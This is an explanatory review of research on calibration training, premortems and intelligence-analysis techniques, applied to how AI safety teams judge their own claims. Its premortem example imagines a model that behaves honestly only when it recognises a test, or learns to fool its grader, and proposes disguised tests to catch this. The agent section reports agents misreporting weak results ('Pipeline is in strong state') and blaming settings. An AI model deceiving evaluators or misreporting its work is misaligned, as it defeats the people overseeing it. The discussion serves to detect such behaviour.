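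The briefing made people more cautious. Their average answer was 23 percentage points away from 50% (equivalent to answering 73% or 27%), compared with 28 points (78% or 22%) without the briefing. The average Brier score improved from 0.291 to 0.274, and Friedman attributes 91% of this gain to greater caution. That estimate is imprecise (95% confidence interval from 65% to more than 100%), so caution may account for all of the gain.

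This is a good improvement for two minutes of reading, but the informed group still did worse than someone who answered 50% to every question, who would have scored 0.250. The briefing closed only about two-fifths of the gap. Statements to which the officials gave higher probabilities tended to be true more often, but their overconfidence cancelled out the value of what they knew. Friedman advises officials to treat a 90% hunch as closer to 60%.

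Each official took only one survey, so we don't know whether those who read the briefing would still have been cautious a week later. Friedman says some brief exercises may put people in a cautious frame of mind without teaching a lasting skill. If the briefing works this way, a team would benefit more from reading it before every important estimate than once a year.

A shift towards caution can also do harm, as Kelly and Mandel found with the commercial course. Their 70 Canadian intelligence analysts answered questions about the populations of large cities about a week before the course, and most answered a matching set within a few days of finishing it. Some questions were true-or-false statements about which of two cities was larger. Others required a range that the analyst was 90% sure contained a city's population.

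The combined results looked excellent. The average gap between confidence and accuracy, ignoring its direction, fell from 0.33 to 0.19. Average overconfidence, which lets gaps in opposite directions cancel out, fell from 21 percentage points to 1.

The 1 is misleading because the analysts made opposite mistakes on the two kinds of question. Before the course, they were overconfident in their ranges but underconfident on the true-or-false questions. Afterwards they gave wider ranges, which helped, but they also gave lower confidence on the true-or-false questions, which made their underconfidence worse. The study's averages imply that the share of ranges containing the answer rose from less than half to between two-thirds and three-quarters, and that the analysts ended up at least 12 points underconfident on the true-or-false questions. Kelly and Mandel would have found the course very effective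 if they had used only ranges, but harmful if they had used only true-or-false questions.

Kelly and Mandel conclude that the course shifted the analysts' bias without improving their ability to monitor their own judgment. The analysts did not become more confident where they had been underconfident, and those who improved most on one kind of question did not tend to improve on the other. Both should have happened if the analysts had learned to recognise when they were likely to be wrong.

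The study had no control group, so taking a second test could have contributed to the changes. But retesting alone doesn't easily explain why people became less confident on questions where they were already underconfident. The course is a better explanation, because it covered overconfidence far more than underconfidence, and its advice to imagine being wrong and start with very wide ranges pushes everyone toward lower confidence.

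### Learning about oneself and learning about the subject

An older experiment, Stone and Opel's *Training to Improve Calibration and Discrimination* (2000), separated the two kinds of learning a team might need. In it, 84 students viewed slides of artworks and gave the probability that each work came from the later of two periods, such as the Renaissance rather than the Middle Ages. They judged 100 slides, were randomly assigned to three groups, and then judged 100 more.

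One group received feedback on its errors. An experimenter showed each student a graph of his or her own calibration and spent a few minutes explaining how to improve it. Another group heard a 30-minute lecture on art history, with no feedback on calibration. The third did an unrelated task. These were the results on the harder slides:

| Group | Overconfidence (percentage points) | Discrimination | Brier score |
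|---|---|---|---|
| Feedback on errors | 18.8 → 10.6 | 0.048 → 0.039 | 0.293 → 0.259 |
| Art history lecture | 17.6 → 18.4 | 0.054 → 0.092 | 0.287 → 0.233 |
| Neither | 18.8 → 16.8 | 0.055 → 0.056 | 0.286 → 0.273 |

Feedback taught students only about themselves, and it reduced their overconfidence without improving their discrimination. Students who heard the lecture learned about the paintings and got better at discrimination. They had the best scores by the end, even though the lecture had not reduced their overconfidence, which was still large.

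On the easier slides, the students were only about 4 points overconfident at first. Feedback lowered this by 6 points, leaving them slightly underconfident. It had lowered overconfidence by 8 points on the hard slides, so the students were lowering their confidence by about the same amount whether or not they needed to. The lecture raised overconfidence on the easy slides from 4 points to 11, because the students' confidence grew more than their knowledge did.

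This may be the most useful result for an AI safety team. A seminar on how earlier monitors failed could help researchers tell which new monitors will fail, but it could also leave them too sure of their new expertise. Feedback on their own forecasts could correct that. It would make sense to offer both, although nobody in Stone and Opel's experiment received both.

### From general knowledge to the job

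Commercial calibration courses use general-knowledge questions because the answers are available immediately and everyone can take part. Employers have to hope that the caution people learn from these questions carries over to their work.

Babadimas, Boras and colleagues (2019), in *Transferability of calibration training between knowledge domains*, tested whether calibration training in one subject carries over to another. They asked 54 petroleum engineering students and recent graduates in Australia to answer general knowledge questions with ranges they were 80% sure contained the right answer. The researchers then sent half of them a document explaining overconfidence, with graphs of their own results and advice on how to improve, and sent the other half nothing. Everyone then answered more general knowledge questions and a set on petroleum engineering, such as how many times stiffer a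 certain sandstone is than coal.

Among people who received feedback, the share of ranges containing the answer rose from 42% to about 60% on general knowledge questions, still well short of 80%. On petroleum engineering questions it was 50%, almost the same as for people who received no feedback.

The untrained group did just as well on petroleum as the trained group, which suggests that the training didn't transfer. The trained group did better on petroleum (50%) than it had on general knowledge before training (42%), so perhaps half of the improvement carried over, but this is weaker evidence than the comparison between groups. The experiment was a small undergraduate project, and the comparison wasn't entirely clean because the researchers moved two people who failed a quiz on the feedback into the untrained group.

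Only the subject of the questions changed. Babadimas and colleagues suggest that the engineers didn't recognise that the lesson applied to their own field. If so, a reminder might help, though the experiment didn't include one. They also noticed that 31 of the 54 had previously taken a course that taught calibration, and that they were no better calibrated than the rest. This is some evidence against one course having a lasting effect.

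Other researchers have tried to make training cheaper by automating it. *Calibration Feedback With the Practical Scoring Rule Does Not Improve Calibration* (Martin and Mandel, 2025) reports two experiments, with 610 and 871 people, who judged which of two cities was larger and said how confident they were. Some saw only whether each answer was right. Others also got a score based partly on their confidence and regular reports on whether they were overconfident or underconfident. Neither kind of feedback improved calibration compared with a control group.

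Gruetzemacher, Lee and Paradice (2023) had more success in *Calibration training for improving probabilistic judgments using an interactive app*. In their American football forecasting tournament, 153 business students each made 52 forecasts over 11 weeks. Less than half an hour of the app's more challenging training modestly reduced overconfidence and improved calibration. The study was exploratory and compared similar students matched after the fact, so it is weaker evidence than Martin and Mandel's controlled experiments.

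Differences in teaching may explain why Stone and Opel's training succeeded while Martin and Mandel got a null result. Someone explained to each of Stone and Opel's students what their graph showed, then had them repeat the advice. Martin and Mandel note that methods which have worked usually involve intensive sessions with an experienced facilitator. If so, a company that buys an app because it is cheap may be leaving out the facilitator who makes the training work.

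### What a safety team could practise on

On this evidence, calibration training usually lowers stated confidence, which improves calibration when people start out overconfident but can worsen it when they don't. Feedback on errors does not seem to improve discrimination by itself. The Good Judgment Project's training may have improved it, but this is disputed. None of these trials measured whether training changed an organization's decisions.

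Training is therefore worth trying if a team has already found that it is overconfident, but the team should practise on its own work. Experiments that will soon have results are the most convenient material. Before a training run, each researcher could state the probability that it will reduce deception by at least a fifth, and give a 90% range for the size of the change. Before a red-team exercise, they could forecast how many attacks will get past the monitor. *Alignment Forecasting* describes a benchmark with hundreds of similar questions about fine-tuning, and the team could draw more from published papers whose results none of its members have seen.

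The questions should include both easy and hard ones, and should ask for both probabilities and ranges. Otherwise the team could, like Kelly and Mandel's analysts, improve on one kind of question while getting worse on another, and not notice. Feedback should show each researcher where they are underconfident as well as overconfident. Someone who says 70% and is right 95% of the time is underconfident.

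The wording of a question can also raise the probabilities people give. Friedman gave some officials a statement, such as that ISIS had killed more civilians than Boko Haram, and gave others the opposite statement. The two groups' average probabilities should have added up to about 100%, but across 280 questions the sum averaged 110%. People seem to find it easier to think of reasons why a statement is true than why it is false. A team could ask half its members how likely the monitor is to catch most attacks and the other half how likely it is not to. If the two halves' average answers add up to 110%, some of the team's confidence comes from the wording. The team can do this check before anyone knows the right answer, but the result can't show which half is closer to the truth.

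A team also has to decide whether to correct individual estimates or its group estimate. Moore and colleagues mention that the Good Judgment Project's statisticians moved averaged forecasts further from 50%, even though the individual forecasters were slightly overconfident, because people often know different things. Suppose three researchers each think a method has a 50% chance of working. Each then runs a separate, equally informative test that raises their estimate to 70%. Their average is 70%, but if the tests are independent, the combined results justify about 93%. If all three had instead read the same test report, 70% would be right. Training each researcher to be more cautious and then taking a simple average could therefore leave the group underconfident when its members have different evidence.

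A company could easily test whether training works on its own staff. It could randomly assign half of its researchers to take the course in spring and the rest to take it in autumn. Over the summer, everyone would forecast the same experiments by the same deadlines, so differences in question choice or timing would not affect the comparison. Twenty researchers forecasting 30 experiments would produce 600 forecasts, but these would be less informative than forecasts of 600 separate experiments, because one surprising result could make everyone wrong at once. The company could then compare the two groups on confidence, calibration and discrimination. It could also record which methods each researcher would have dropped, to see whether the course changed their choices as well as their forecasts.

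## Do premortems work?

Feedback on past errors shows people how often they are wrong in general. A premortem examines one particular plan, so it might also help a team see which of its claims to doubt. In most trials, premortems have made people less confident, but researchers have rarely checked whether they made people more accurate.

### The procedure

The usual version comes from *Performing a Project Premortem* (2007), a short article by the psychologist Gary Klein. It has five steps:

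1. The team hears a briefing on the plan.
2. The leader announces that the project has failed spectacularly.
3. For a few minutes, everyone works alone and writes down every reason they can think of for the failure, especially reasons they would normally be too polite to mention.
4. Each person reads out one reason, starting with the project manager, and the group keeps going round until it has recorded them all.
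5. Afterwards, the project manager goes through the list looking for ways to strengthen the plan.

Koellinger and Treffers (2015), in *Joy Leads to Overconfidence, and a Simple Countermeasure*, give two reasons why premortems might work. First, a premortem frees people's imagination. Participants assume the plan has already failed and must explain why, whereas someone who likes the plan can honestly answer "not much" when asked in an ordinary review what might go wrong. Second, it makes doubt legitimate. Pointing out a flaw in a colleague's method can look disloyal, but in a premortem the leader has asked for it.

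Klein's best example illustrates the second reason. A team was building software for military air-campaign planners, and one member had said nothing during a long kickoff meeting. In the premortem he said that one of the algorithms wouldn't easily fit on some of the laptops in the field, so the software would take hours when users needed quick results. The developers had already created a shortcut but had been reluctant to mention it, so members of the team knew about both the problem and the solution before the premortem began.

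If a safety team's researchers already have doubts they don't voice, an anonymous form might bring them out as well as a premortem would. But the form won't reveal weaknesses the researchers haven't thought of, so it would help the team to know which problem it has.

### Thirty percent more reasons

Collins points out in *The premortem*, an online review of the evidence, that in 1989 research by Deborah Mitchell, Jay Russo and Nancy Pennington, people who imagined that an event had certainly happened came up with about 30% more reasons for it. The researchers did not assess whether the reasons were any good, so the extra ones could all be wrong. Klein overstated the finding when he wrote that imagining an event has already happened "increases the ability to correctly identify reasons for future outcomes by 30%."

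*A Human-Centered Approach to Interactive Machine Learning* (2019) repeats the mistake as advice to people building AI systems. *Use of Premortem Technique in Risk Identification* (2017) repeats it in a slightly weaker form ("up to 30%"). That paper is from EFCOG, a group of contractors that run US Department of Energy sites.

A longer list of possible failures can be useful if someone checks it, but it is poor evidence about whether the plan will work. A clever team can think of a dozen ways for even a sound method to fail.

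### Lower confidence, at least for a while

Veinott, Klein and Wiggins (2010), in *Evaluating the effectiveness of the PreMortem technique on plan confidence*, had 178 university students each use one of five methods to assess a lockdown plan for an H1N1 flu epidemic. According to Collins's summary, the premortem lowered confidence in the plan about twice as much as listing pros and cons or listing only cons. The students then wrote down solutions to the problems they had found, and confidence rose most in the premortem group.

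That rebound matters because real premortems also end with a list of fixes. The team's renewed confidence is justified if the fixes are good, but the students had only written theirs down without trying them. A safety team could easily do the same and leave the meeting feeling that it had dealt with the problems. It should give its final estimate after testing the fixes.

*Premortem*, by Keysor, Wojtyna and Veinott, used a cybersecurity scenario in which a university tells people to change their passwords after a possible breach. Fifty-three students rated their confidence in a plan from 0 to 100. One group then did a premortem, imagining that the plan had failed completely, while a second imagined that it had succeeded completely and a third did an unrelated task. Confidence fell more in the premortem group than in the other two, a large effect by the usual standards of psychology (d = 0.81).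 The comparison with imagined success suggests that people have to think about failure, not just think hard about the plan, for their confidence to fall.

A second experiment found no clear difference between doing a premortem alone and doing one in a group, but with only 43 students, it was probably too small to detect anything but a large difference. If the result holds up, researchers could do the exercise alone before a meeting, so that a senior colleague can't steer it.

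Klein invented the premortem and helped to run the 2010 trial, and Veinott worked on both studies. Developers' own studies of education programmes tend to find larger benefits than independent ones, so the true effects of premortems may be smaller than these two studies found. But premortems do seem to lower confidence. Gandhi, Duke and Schweitzer also found this in *Problems with Premortems*, which looked for side effects of the method. Their four online studies had 2,345 participants: 937 predicted NBA basketball playoff results, 708 made fantasy football predictions, 615 set themselves a health goal, and 85 solved anagrams in a pilot. Participants either listed at least two reasons for an imagined failure or did an alternative exercise, such as imagining success or imagining an outcome without being told whether it was good or bad. The difference in confidence was clearest between those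 who imagined failure and those who imagined success.

Gandhi and colleagues describe this as a reduction in overconfidence, but they report levels of confidence and don't show whether the new levels were closer to how people actually did. The students' plans in the other two trials were hypothetical, so there was no outcome to compare their confidence with. People doing a premortem list only reasons to expect failure, so the exercise would presumably have lowered the confidence of underconfident people too.

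### Blaming bad luck

The side effect that Gandhi and colleagues found was that, after a premortem, people were more likely to blame their imagined failure on things outside their control, such as bad luck or the weather, than on their own skill or effort. When the researchers gave people a chance to improve their results, for example by doing research or changing a prediction, those who had done a premortem were no more likely to take it.

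Outside causes are sometimes the right answer. A basketball fan, for example, can't prevent a star player's injury. Blaming outside causes is harder to justify for someone who has set a health goal, and harder still for a team that designed the method, the tests and the training data. The participants also worked alone online. In Klein's version, a colleague might object to a weak excuse, although colleagues who share responsibility for a project might be just as willing to blame someone else.

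### Does the plan change?

Gallop, Willy and Bischoff's experiment with 101 experienced programme managers and engineers, published in 2016, is some of the best evidence for premortems. According to Collins, the researchers randomly assigned people to teams of four to six and trained each team in either premortems or ordinary brainstorming. Every team then got the same real case, about a torpedo that had exploded only on contact until engineers added a fuse to detonate it near the target. The teams had 45 minutes to identify risks and recommend changes to the plan.

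A panel of senior faculty judged the results without knowing which technique a team had used. Premortem teams found more risks that were both creative and plausible, and proposed better changes. They were also more likely to identify the serious problems that had surprised the original engineers.

This trial comes closer than the others to measuring accuracy, because the researchers could compare the lists with what had gone wrong. But the comparison counts correctly predicted problems, so a team that lists more risks will tend to score higher. Participants didn't have to estimate how likely each risk was. The sample is also small, since 101 people make only about 17 to 25 teams.

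*Premortem light* (2016) reports a field experiment with 48 army officer cadets at Michigan Tech. Small teams completed six unfamiliar challenges, using a short premortem for half of them and their normal way of checking a plan for the others. With the premortem, they made better plans, got stuck on one approach less often and made fewer errors, and the course took no longer overall. This is the strongest evidence that a premortem can change what a team does. But the cadets could all see a bad plan fail within minutes, whereas an AI safety team's bad plan for detecting deception might appear to work for years.

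Premortems look less promising for longer projects. *Premortems in Game Development Teams* (Roose, Lehman and Veinott, 2023) followed ten teams, with 68 members in total, that each spent a year making a video game. In premortems near the start, the teams identified an average of 17.8 reasons for failure and 16.7 ways to deal with them. One common reason was that the game was too complicated, with too many levels or branching storylines, yet few teams simplified their game. The study had no comparison group, so perhaps even fewer would have done so without the premortem. Still, a team at an AI company could easily respond in a similar way, by adding another monitor and a paragraph on limitations while keeping its claim and launch date.

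EFCOG's paper covers 39 premortems at the Savannah River nuclear site. They identified 1,232 risks, or about 32 each in roughly three hours. Of the 425 risks that ended up in the projects' official registers, 313 (74%) came from premortems. That share makes premortems look better than they are, because they came first and got credit for every obvious risk. Later reviews, which went through each project part by part, could add only risks the premortems had missed, and they still found 112. EFCOG sensibly recommends doing both, and suggests inviting a "wild card," an experienced person from outside the project.

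Writing the list down can cause problems. The Atlantic Council (2017) published advice on premortems for government strategies from people who had run them quietly, in a trusted group, without a written record. They feared leaks and worried that participants would use the exercise to water down or delay a plan. An AI company might worry about how a page headed "Why our model deceived people" would look in court. Even if a team doesn't keep the list, it should record its probabilities from before and after the premortem and the experiments it decided to run.

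Premortems usually lower stated confidence. None of these trials appears to report whether premortems improve calibration or discrimination. Their effect on action is mixed, with good results from the cadets and torpedo teams and disappointing ones from the game developers and online participants.

### A premortem on a claim about deception

Suppose a team has trained a model not to deceive people. The model deceived in 20% of test conversations before training and in none of 500 afterwards. The team would like to say that it has removed the model's tendency to deceive, so it makes a prediction it can score, which is that the model will deceive in fewer than 1% of conversations in new tests written by outsiders. Each member privately writes down the probability that this prediction is correct, and the average is 90%.

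The leader then says: "It's six months from now. The outsiders found deception in 15% of conversations. Why?" Here are six of the answers.

| Reason for the failure | What the team can do next |
|---|---|
| The model recognises our tests and is honest only there | Disguise some tests as ordinary work and compare the results |
| It learned to avoid the wording that our automatic grader looks for | Have people who don't know the grader's rules read a sample of answers |
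| We tested short chats, and it deceives during long tasks | Run long tasks in which it makes mistakes it could hide |
| Another team fine-tuned the model after we had finished | Nothing, as written |
| The outsiders' questions were unfair | Nothing, as written |
| We didn't get enough computing time | Nothing, as written |

The top three lead to experiments. For example, if the model does recognise tests, it should deceive more often in disguised tests, and the team can check for that this week. The bottom three would give the team an excuse after the failure but wouldn't help prevent it.

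Some excuses contain a usable idea. "Another team fine-tuned the model" could become "fine-tuning removes the honesty," which the team can check by fine-tuning a copy on unrelated data. "The questions were unfair" could become "our own questions were too narrow," and the team should then ask an outsider for fifty new ones now. The complaint about computing time doesn't suggest an experiment, but it may be a good reason to ask for more time or make a smaller claim. For each item, the team can ask, "If this were true, what would we see that we haven't looked for yet?"

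The team's confidence should change mostly in response to the experiments. Suppose the team thinks there is a 20% chance that the model recognises its tests. If it does, the disguised tests have an 80% chance of revealing it. If it doesn't, they have a 5% chance of raising a false alarm. A positive result would then raise the team's estimate from 20% to 80%, and a negative result would lower it to 5%. Writing "it recognises our tests" on a whiteboard in a premortem provides no such evidence. It should lower the team's confidence only if the team had overlooked or underrated the possibility.

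A team that did this for thirty claims could also test whether premortems improve its discrimination by checking whether its confidence fell more on the claims that later failed than on those that held up. Researchers have made this comparison for AI agents, but not for people.

### AI agents that review their own work

AI agents do a growing share of AI research, including some of the alignment research described earlier, so it matters how well they judge what they produce. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) gave 100 programming tasks to agents built on three models that have since been replaced. A second agent, built on the same model, then reviewed each proposed code change and estimated the probability that it was correct. Some reviewers got ordinary instructions, and others were told to look for bugs before giving an estimate.

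The last column below gives the chance that a reviewer rated a working change above a broken one, where 0.50 is no better than guessing.

| Model | Changes that worked | Overconfidence (percentage points), ordinary → bug-finding | Brier score | Telling working from broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 39 → 26 | 0.40 → 0.31 | 0.58 → 0.55 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 55 → 40 | 0.65 → 0.51 | 0.51 → 0.57 |
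| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 34 → 20 | 0.36 → 0.26 | 0.55 → 0.64 |

Looking for bugs lowered overconfidence by 13 to 15 points and improved calibration for all three models. But the agents were still so overconfident that each would have got a better Brier score by answering 50% every time.

GPT-5.2-Codex's calibration improved because its confidence fell by about the same amount on broken changes (12 points) and working ones (11 points). A simple statistical correction to the ordinary reviews would have removed nearly all of the miscalibration, whereas the search for bugs removed less than a third and cost more than twice as much as an ordinary review. The other two models' confidence fell more on broken changes than on working ones, by 18 points versus 5 for Gemini and 16 versus 8 for Claude. These models seem to have become better at telling broken changes from working ones, but each had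 only 22 to 27 working changes, so the differences could be due to chance.

One case shows how checking the code can improve a forecast. An ordinary reviewer gave a plausible one-line fix an 85% chance of working. The bug-finding reviewer followed the code further, noticed that a later step would leave out the new information, and gave the fix a 25% chance. The fix failed. People in a premortem usually can't make this kind of check until after the meeting. The bug-finding reviewer also didn't have to assume that the fix had failed, so the exercise was closer to the work of an assigned critic than to Klein's procedure.

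Doubt alone did little to identify which tasks would fail. When Kaddour and colleagues asked for estimates during the work, Claude's average confidence fell from 58% a quarter of the way through to 17% at the three-quarter mark. It fell by 46 points on tasks that succeeded and 38 points on tasks that failed, so a larger drop was, if anything, a sign of success.

Where the review takes place also matters. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) had models write code and rate whether it was correct. When the code appeared in a new conversation, the models rated a working solution above a broken one 99% of the time. When they rated the code in the same reply where they wrote it, the figure fell to 89%, mainly because they gave their broken code higher marks. Telling a model that the code was its own did not cause this drop. Opening a new conversation is therefore an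 easy precaution, but it won't be enough on harder work, since Kaddour's reviewers were separate agents and still did badly.

More thinking doesn't seem to help much either. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) reports that agents overestimated their own scores on average, and that extra reasoning barely changed this. Giving them more information did reduce the error.

Even an accurate warning may not lead to better work. In *Accurate Failure Prediction in Agents Does Not Imply Effective Failure Prevention* (2026), a critic model interrupted agents that seemed likely to fail and prompted them to reconsider. Depending on the model, only 12% to 25% of these interruptions led to a recovery. The standard message warned that the agent might fail but left out the reasons, which are the part of a premortem that a team can act on.

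AI agents can also make excuses for poor results. *ResearchGym* (2026), a test of agents on real AI research problems, describes agents that blamed their settings or too little training time instead of questioning the approach. One wrote "Pipeline is in strong state" when its average score was about 17 and the method it was trying to beat scored 3,395.

The closest parallel to the game developers is in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026). Agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked on the research questions of two unpublished papers, with six days and $3,000 of model use for each. They got AI reviews of their drafts over dozens of rounds, and the reviews raised many of the problems human experts later found. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats, and neither fundamentally changed its approach after the first ten hours. The researchers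 who wrote the original papers rejected both results, and a second run on one of the questions, with GPT-5.6 Sol, went similarly. Stronger models may do better, but a company can also set a rule, for both agents and human researchers, that a caveat doesn't answer a serious criticism unless someone has also run the experiment the criticism calls for.

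## Did the structured techniques of intelligence agencies reduce bias?

Since the early 2000s, intelligence agencies have trained analysts in structured reasoning techniques and expected them to use these at work. In controlled trials, the best-known technique has not made analysts more accurate, but applying simple arithmetic to their answers has made the answers more accurate.

### Rules before evidence

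For years the techniques were optional for analysts, until US agencies failed to prevent the attacks of 11 September 2001 and then wrongly concluded that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction. Congress then included a section on "alternative analysis" in the *Intelligence Reform and Terrorism Prevention Act of 2004*, and under the U.S. Code, reviewers must check that intelligence reports include alternative analyses "where appropriate." Intelligence Community Directive 203, which sets standards for US analysts, goes further and requires "reasoning techniques and practical mechanisms that reveal and mitigate bias," which in practice means structured techniques. Britain and other allies made similar reforms.

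Artner, Girven and Bruce (2017) found in *Assessing the Value of Structured Analytic Techniques in the U.S. Intelligence Community*, a RAND Corporation study, that agencies had made "little effort" to find out whether the techniques worked. None of the agencies whose staff they interviewed in 2014 routinely measured how the techniques affected the quality of analysis.

Richards Heuer, the CIA analyst who devised the most famous technique, saw little need to test it. When members of an online forum proposed a test in 2010, he replied that starting with several hypotheses was obviously better than starting with one. He said that unless a test reproduced exactly how agencies used his method, he would stick with his "common sense judgment."

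### A matrix for a safety claim

Heuer's Analysis of Competing Hypotheses targets confirmation bias, the tendency to seek out and overweight evidence that supports what one already believes. The analyst lists the possible explanations across the top of a grid and the evidence down the side, then rates how well each piece of evidence fits each explanation, from −2 (very inconsistent) to 2 (very consistent). The analyst can discard evidence that fits every explanation equally well. The analyst then adds up only the negative ratings and favors the explanation with the least evidence against it.

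In the premortem example, the team's model deceived in none of 500 test conversations after training. Suppose the team has since run 50 tests disguised as ordinary work and asked people to read 100 answers that its automatic grader had passed.

| Evidence | The training worked | The model recognises tests | The model has learned to fool the grader |
|---|---|---|---|
| The grader finds no deception in 500 ordinary tests | 2 | 2 | 2 |
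| The grader finds no deception in 50 disguised tests | 2 | −2 | 2 |
| Readers call 2 of the 100 answers misleading | −1 | −1 | 2 |
| **Total of negative ratings** | **−1** | **−3** | **0** |

The top row is useful. The result the team was proudest of fits all three explanations, so it can't help choose between them.

The total is less useful because it ignores how common each explanation is. It ranks "fool the grader" as the most likely explanation. Suppose this kind of training works eight times as often as it teaches a model to fool the grader, and the readers' result is four times as likely if the model is fooling the grader as it is if the training worked. Then "the training worked" is still twice as likely as "fool the grader", even though the technique ranks it second.

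### Fifty analysts and four tribes

In *The “analysis of competing hypotheses” in intelligence analysis*, Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019) tested the technique on 50 analysts at a British intelligence organisation. They randomly chose half to take a half-day course in it before the test, and the rest took the course afterwards.

The analysts had to judge which of four fictional tribes a captured man belonged to. They knew each tribe's share of the population and what proportion of its members had each of 12 characteristics, such as speaking a certain language. Assuming the characteristics were independent, the man was most likely to be a Conda, with a probability of 46%.

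Of the analysts who used the technique, 36% chose the Conda tribe, compared with 33% of those who didn't use it and the 25% expected from guessing. Only 12% of the analysts who used the technique took the tribes' population shares into account, compared with 52% of the others.

The trial tested what analysts do after an ordinary course in the technique, so its results are useful to an agency that requires the course. It provides little evidence about the technique as Heuer designed it, because only five of the 25 trained analysts followed the rule of counting just the evidence against each tribe. Another 19 counted evidence on both sides, which makes more statistical sense.

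The analysts also gave a probability for each of the four tribes. These should have added up to 100%, but their total averaged 154% without the technique and 177% with it. The typical probability was 21 percentage points from the correct one without the technique and 26 with it. With only 50 people, both differences could be due to chance, so the trial doesn't prove that the technique does harm.

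Trained analysts were much better at recognising which of the 12 characteristics were informative, but this didn't lead to better probability estimates. Their ratings had a correlation of 0.68 with a statistical measure of usefulness, compared with 0.17 for the others.

### More realistic evidence

The tribes problem is artificial because real analysts rarely get exact percentages. *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence* (Karvetski and Mandel, 2020) used vaguer evidence. Its 227 participants, Canadian graduates recruited online, judged whether graffiti suspects were gang members or street artists. Participants might read that a background check found one answer "likely," while two informants of differing reliability disagreed.

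These cases had no correct answers, so the researchers tested whether people's judgments were consistent. The technique didn't help on any of their measures. When people saw the same case twice with the roles of gang member and street artist swapped, their answers differed by 22 points with the technique and 18 without it, a small difference that could be due to chance. When people using the grid got a tip they considered no better than a coin flip, it still moved their ratings about a third as much as a conclusive tip did.

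Karvetski and Mandel also describe an experiment in which users of the technique treated two perfectly correlated clues as separate pieces of evidence. A safety team would make the same mistake if it counted five tests with the same flaw as five separate pieces of evidence.

The grid layout Heuer recommends, with hypotheses in columns, may be wrong. In *Effects of task structure and confirmation bias in alternative hypotheses evaluation*, Dhami, Belton and colleagues (2024) ran an experiment with 161 university staff and students and found less confirmation bias when the hypotheses were in rows, but not when they were in columns. Most of the 62 Dutch military analysts in their second study showed no confirmation bias on the task, so there was little bias for a technique to reduce.

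Mandel or Dhami, both critics of the technique, worked on most of these trials, but a separate trial with 191 law students also found no benefit. The most favorable result comes from a 2000 study that Artner and colleagues mention. Structured hypothesis testing markedly improved military analysts' accuracy in one of its experiments but made little difference in another.

### What practitioners value

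Many practitioners would say these trials measure the wrong thing. They value the techniques for prompting new ideas and letting readers see and challenge how an analyst reached a conclusion. Artner and colleagues compare intelligence officers to football scouts, who help a coach prepare for the opposing team but don't predict who will win.

They also read 63 intelligence reports, of which between a quarter and a third used a structured technique. The reports that used one covered a wider range of possible outcomes, while the others mostly assumed that current trends would continue. The wider range helps readers who need to prepare for surprises, but it was almost guaranteed, because more than half of the reports with a structured technique used alternative scenarios. Nobody checked which reports turned out to be right.

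The tribes trial seems to weaken the claim about visible reasoning. Nine of the 25 analysts who used the technique reached a final conclusion that didn't match their own grid. None of the 16 untrained analysts whose working could be compared with their conclusion had a mismatch. An auditor reading a safety team's grid could likewise see a neat line of reasoning that the team hadn't followed.

Structured techniques might work better if software handled the step that the grid gets wrong. *Individuals vs. BARD* (Korb, Nyberg and colleagues, 2020) tested a program in which people draw a diagram of what causes what and enter the probabilities, and the computer calculates what follows from them. On three reasoning problems, 25 teams using the program did far better than 58 individuals using ordinary office software. However, the program's developers wrote the problems and ran the trial, and the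 teams had the advantage of working together. An official US test of this and three similar systems ended early because too many volunteers dropped out.

### Rescaling and averaging

The tribes trial also tested ways of correcting the analysts' answers after they were given. The simplest correction rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 100%. If a safety team gives the three explanations in its grid 60%, 40% and 50%, the total is 150%, so dividing each by 1.5 gives 40%, 27% and 33%.

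In the trial, this correction reduced the average error from 23 points to 13. A more elaborate version reduced it to 15. Averaging all 50 analysts' corrected answers reduced it to 9, and averaging groups of three achieved most of that last gain.

These numbers overstate the method's benefit a little. Someone who gave every tribe 25% would have been off by 13.5 points, and someone who ignored all 12 characteristics and repeated the population shares would have been off by 9.5. Much of the improvement came from pulling extreme answers towards the middle, and averaging random numbers reduced the error by a similar amount.

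But averaging also helped the analysts put the tribes in the right order, which it didn't do for random numbers. Rescaling can't improve the order, because it leaves each person's ranking unchanged. So averaging improved discrimination in this trial, and Heuer's technique did not.

### Correcting a track record

Recalibration needs more information, because it uses a team's past forecasts to adjust its new ones. Mandel and Barnes used this formula on the 1,514 forecasts from a Canadian intelligence unit:

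t = fᵃ / (fᵃ + (1 − f)ᵃ)

Here f is the original probability and t is the corrected one. When a is 1, the probability doesn't change. A value above 1 moves probabilities away from 50%, and a value below 1 moves them towards it. For the Canadian forecasts, an a of 2.2 worked best. For example, a forecast of 75% means odds of 3 to 1. Raising 3 to the power of 2.2 gives about 11, so the corrected odds are about 11 to 1, or 92%.

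The team in the opening example gave each of ten methods a 90% chance of working, but only six worked. The same correction would turn its 90% into 99% and worsen its Brier score from 0.33 to 0.39. The team needs a value of about 0.18, which turns 90% into 60%.

The Canadian analysts were on the right side of 50% in 94% of their forecasts and well calibrated overall, but too cautious. They were most underconfident on hard questions, where people are usually most overconfident, and on the questions that mattered most to policy makers. Mandel and Barnes suspect that having to defend forecasts to sceptical managers made the analysts careful.

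The researchers could measure this underconfidence only because the unit's analysts put numbers on their forecasts in internal drafts; those numbers did not appear in the finished reports.

Mandel and Barnes chose the recalibration value of 2.2 using the same forecasts on which they measured the improvement, so it would probably improve new forecasts less. They advise other organisations not to copy the correction without studying their own forecasting record. Readers also need to know that forecasts have been recalibrated, in case they already adjust the numbers themselves. Like any bias shift, recalibration can't improve discrimination.

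### What an AI company might copy

Agencies have been slower to adopt methods that produce numbers. *A Case Study of Crowdsourcing in the U.S. Intelligence Community* (Samotin, Friedman and Horowitz, 2022) reports that US intelligence struggled to bring crowdsourced forecasts into its reports, despite sponsoring work on them for a decade. *Aligning Forecasting Methods to Support Intelligence Community Analytic Tradecraft* (Stebbins, Dictus and Gistaro, 2026) proposes adding forecasting methods to the established techniques without replacing any.

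Agencies probably adopted structured techniques partly because a completed grid looks rigorous. It takes effort, leaves a record and lets a supervisor see that the analyst considered alternatives. Once a prestigious agency requires it, the others don't want to seem careless. Artner and colleagues take the agencies' heavy spending on structured techniques as a sign that their experience has been good, but agencies might spend just as much to avoid falling behind. AI companies could easily adopt a standard template for safety arguments for the same reasons, especially if a regulator asked to see it.

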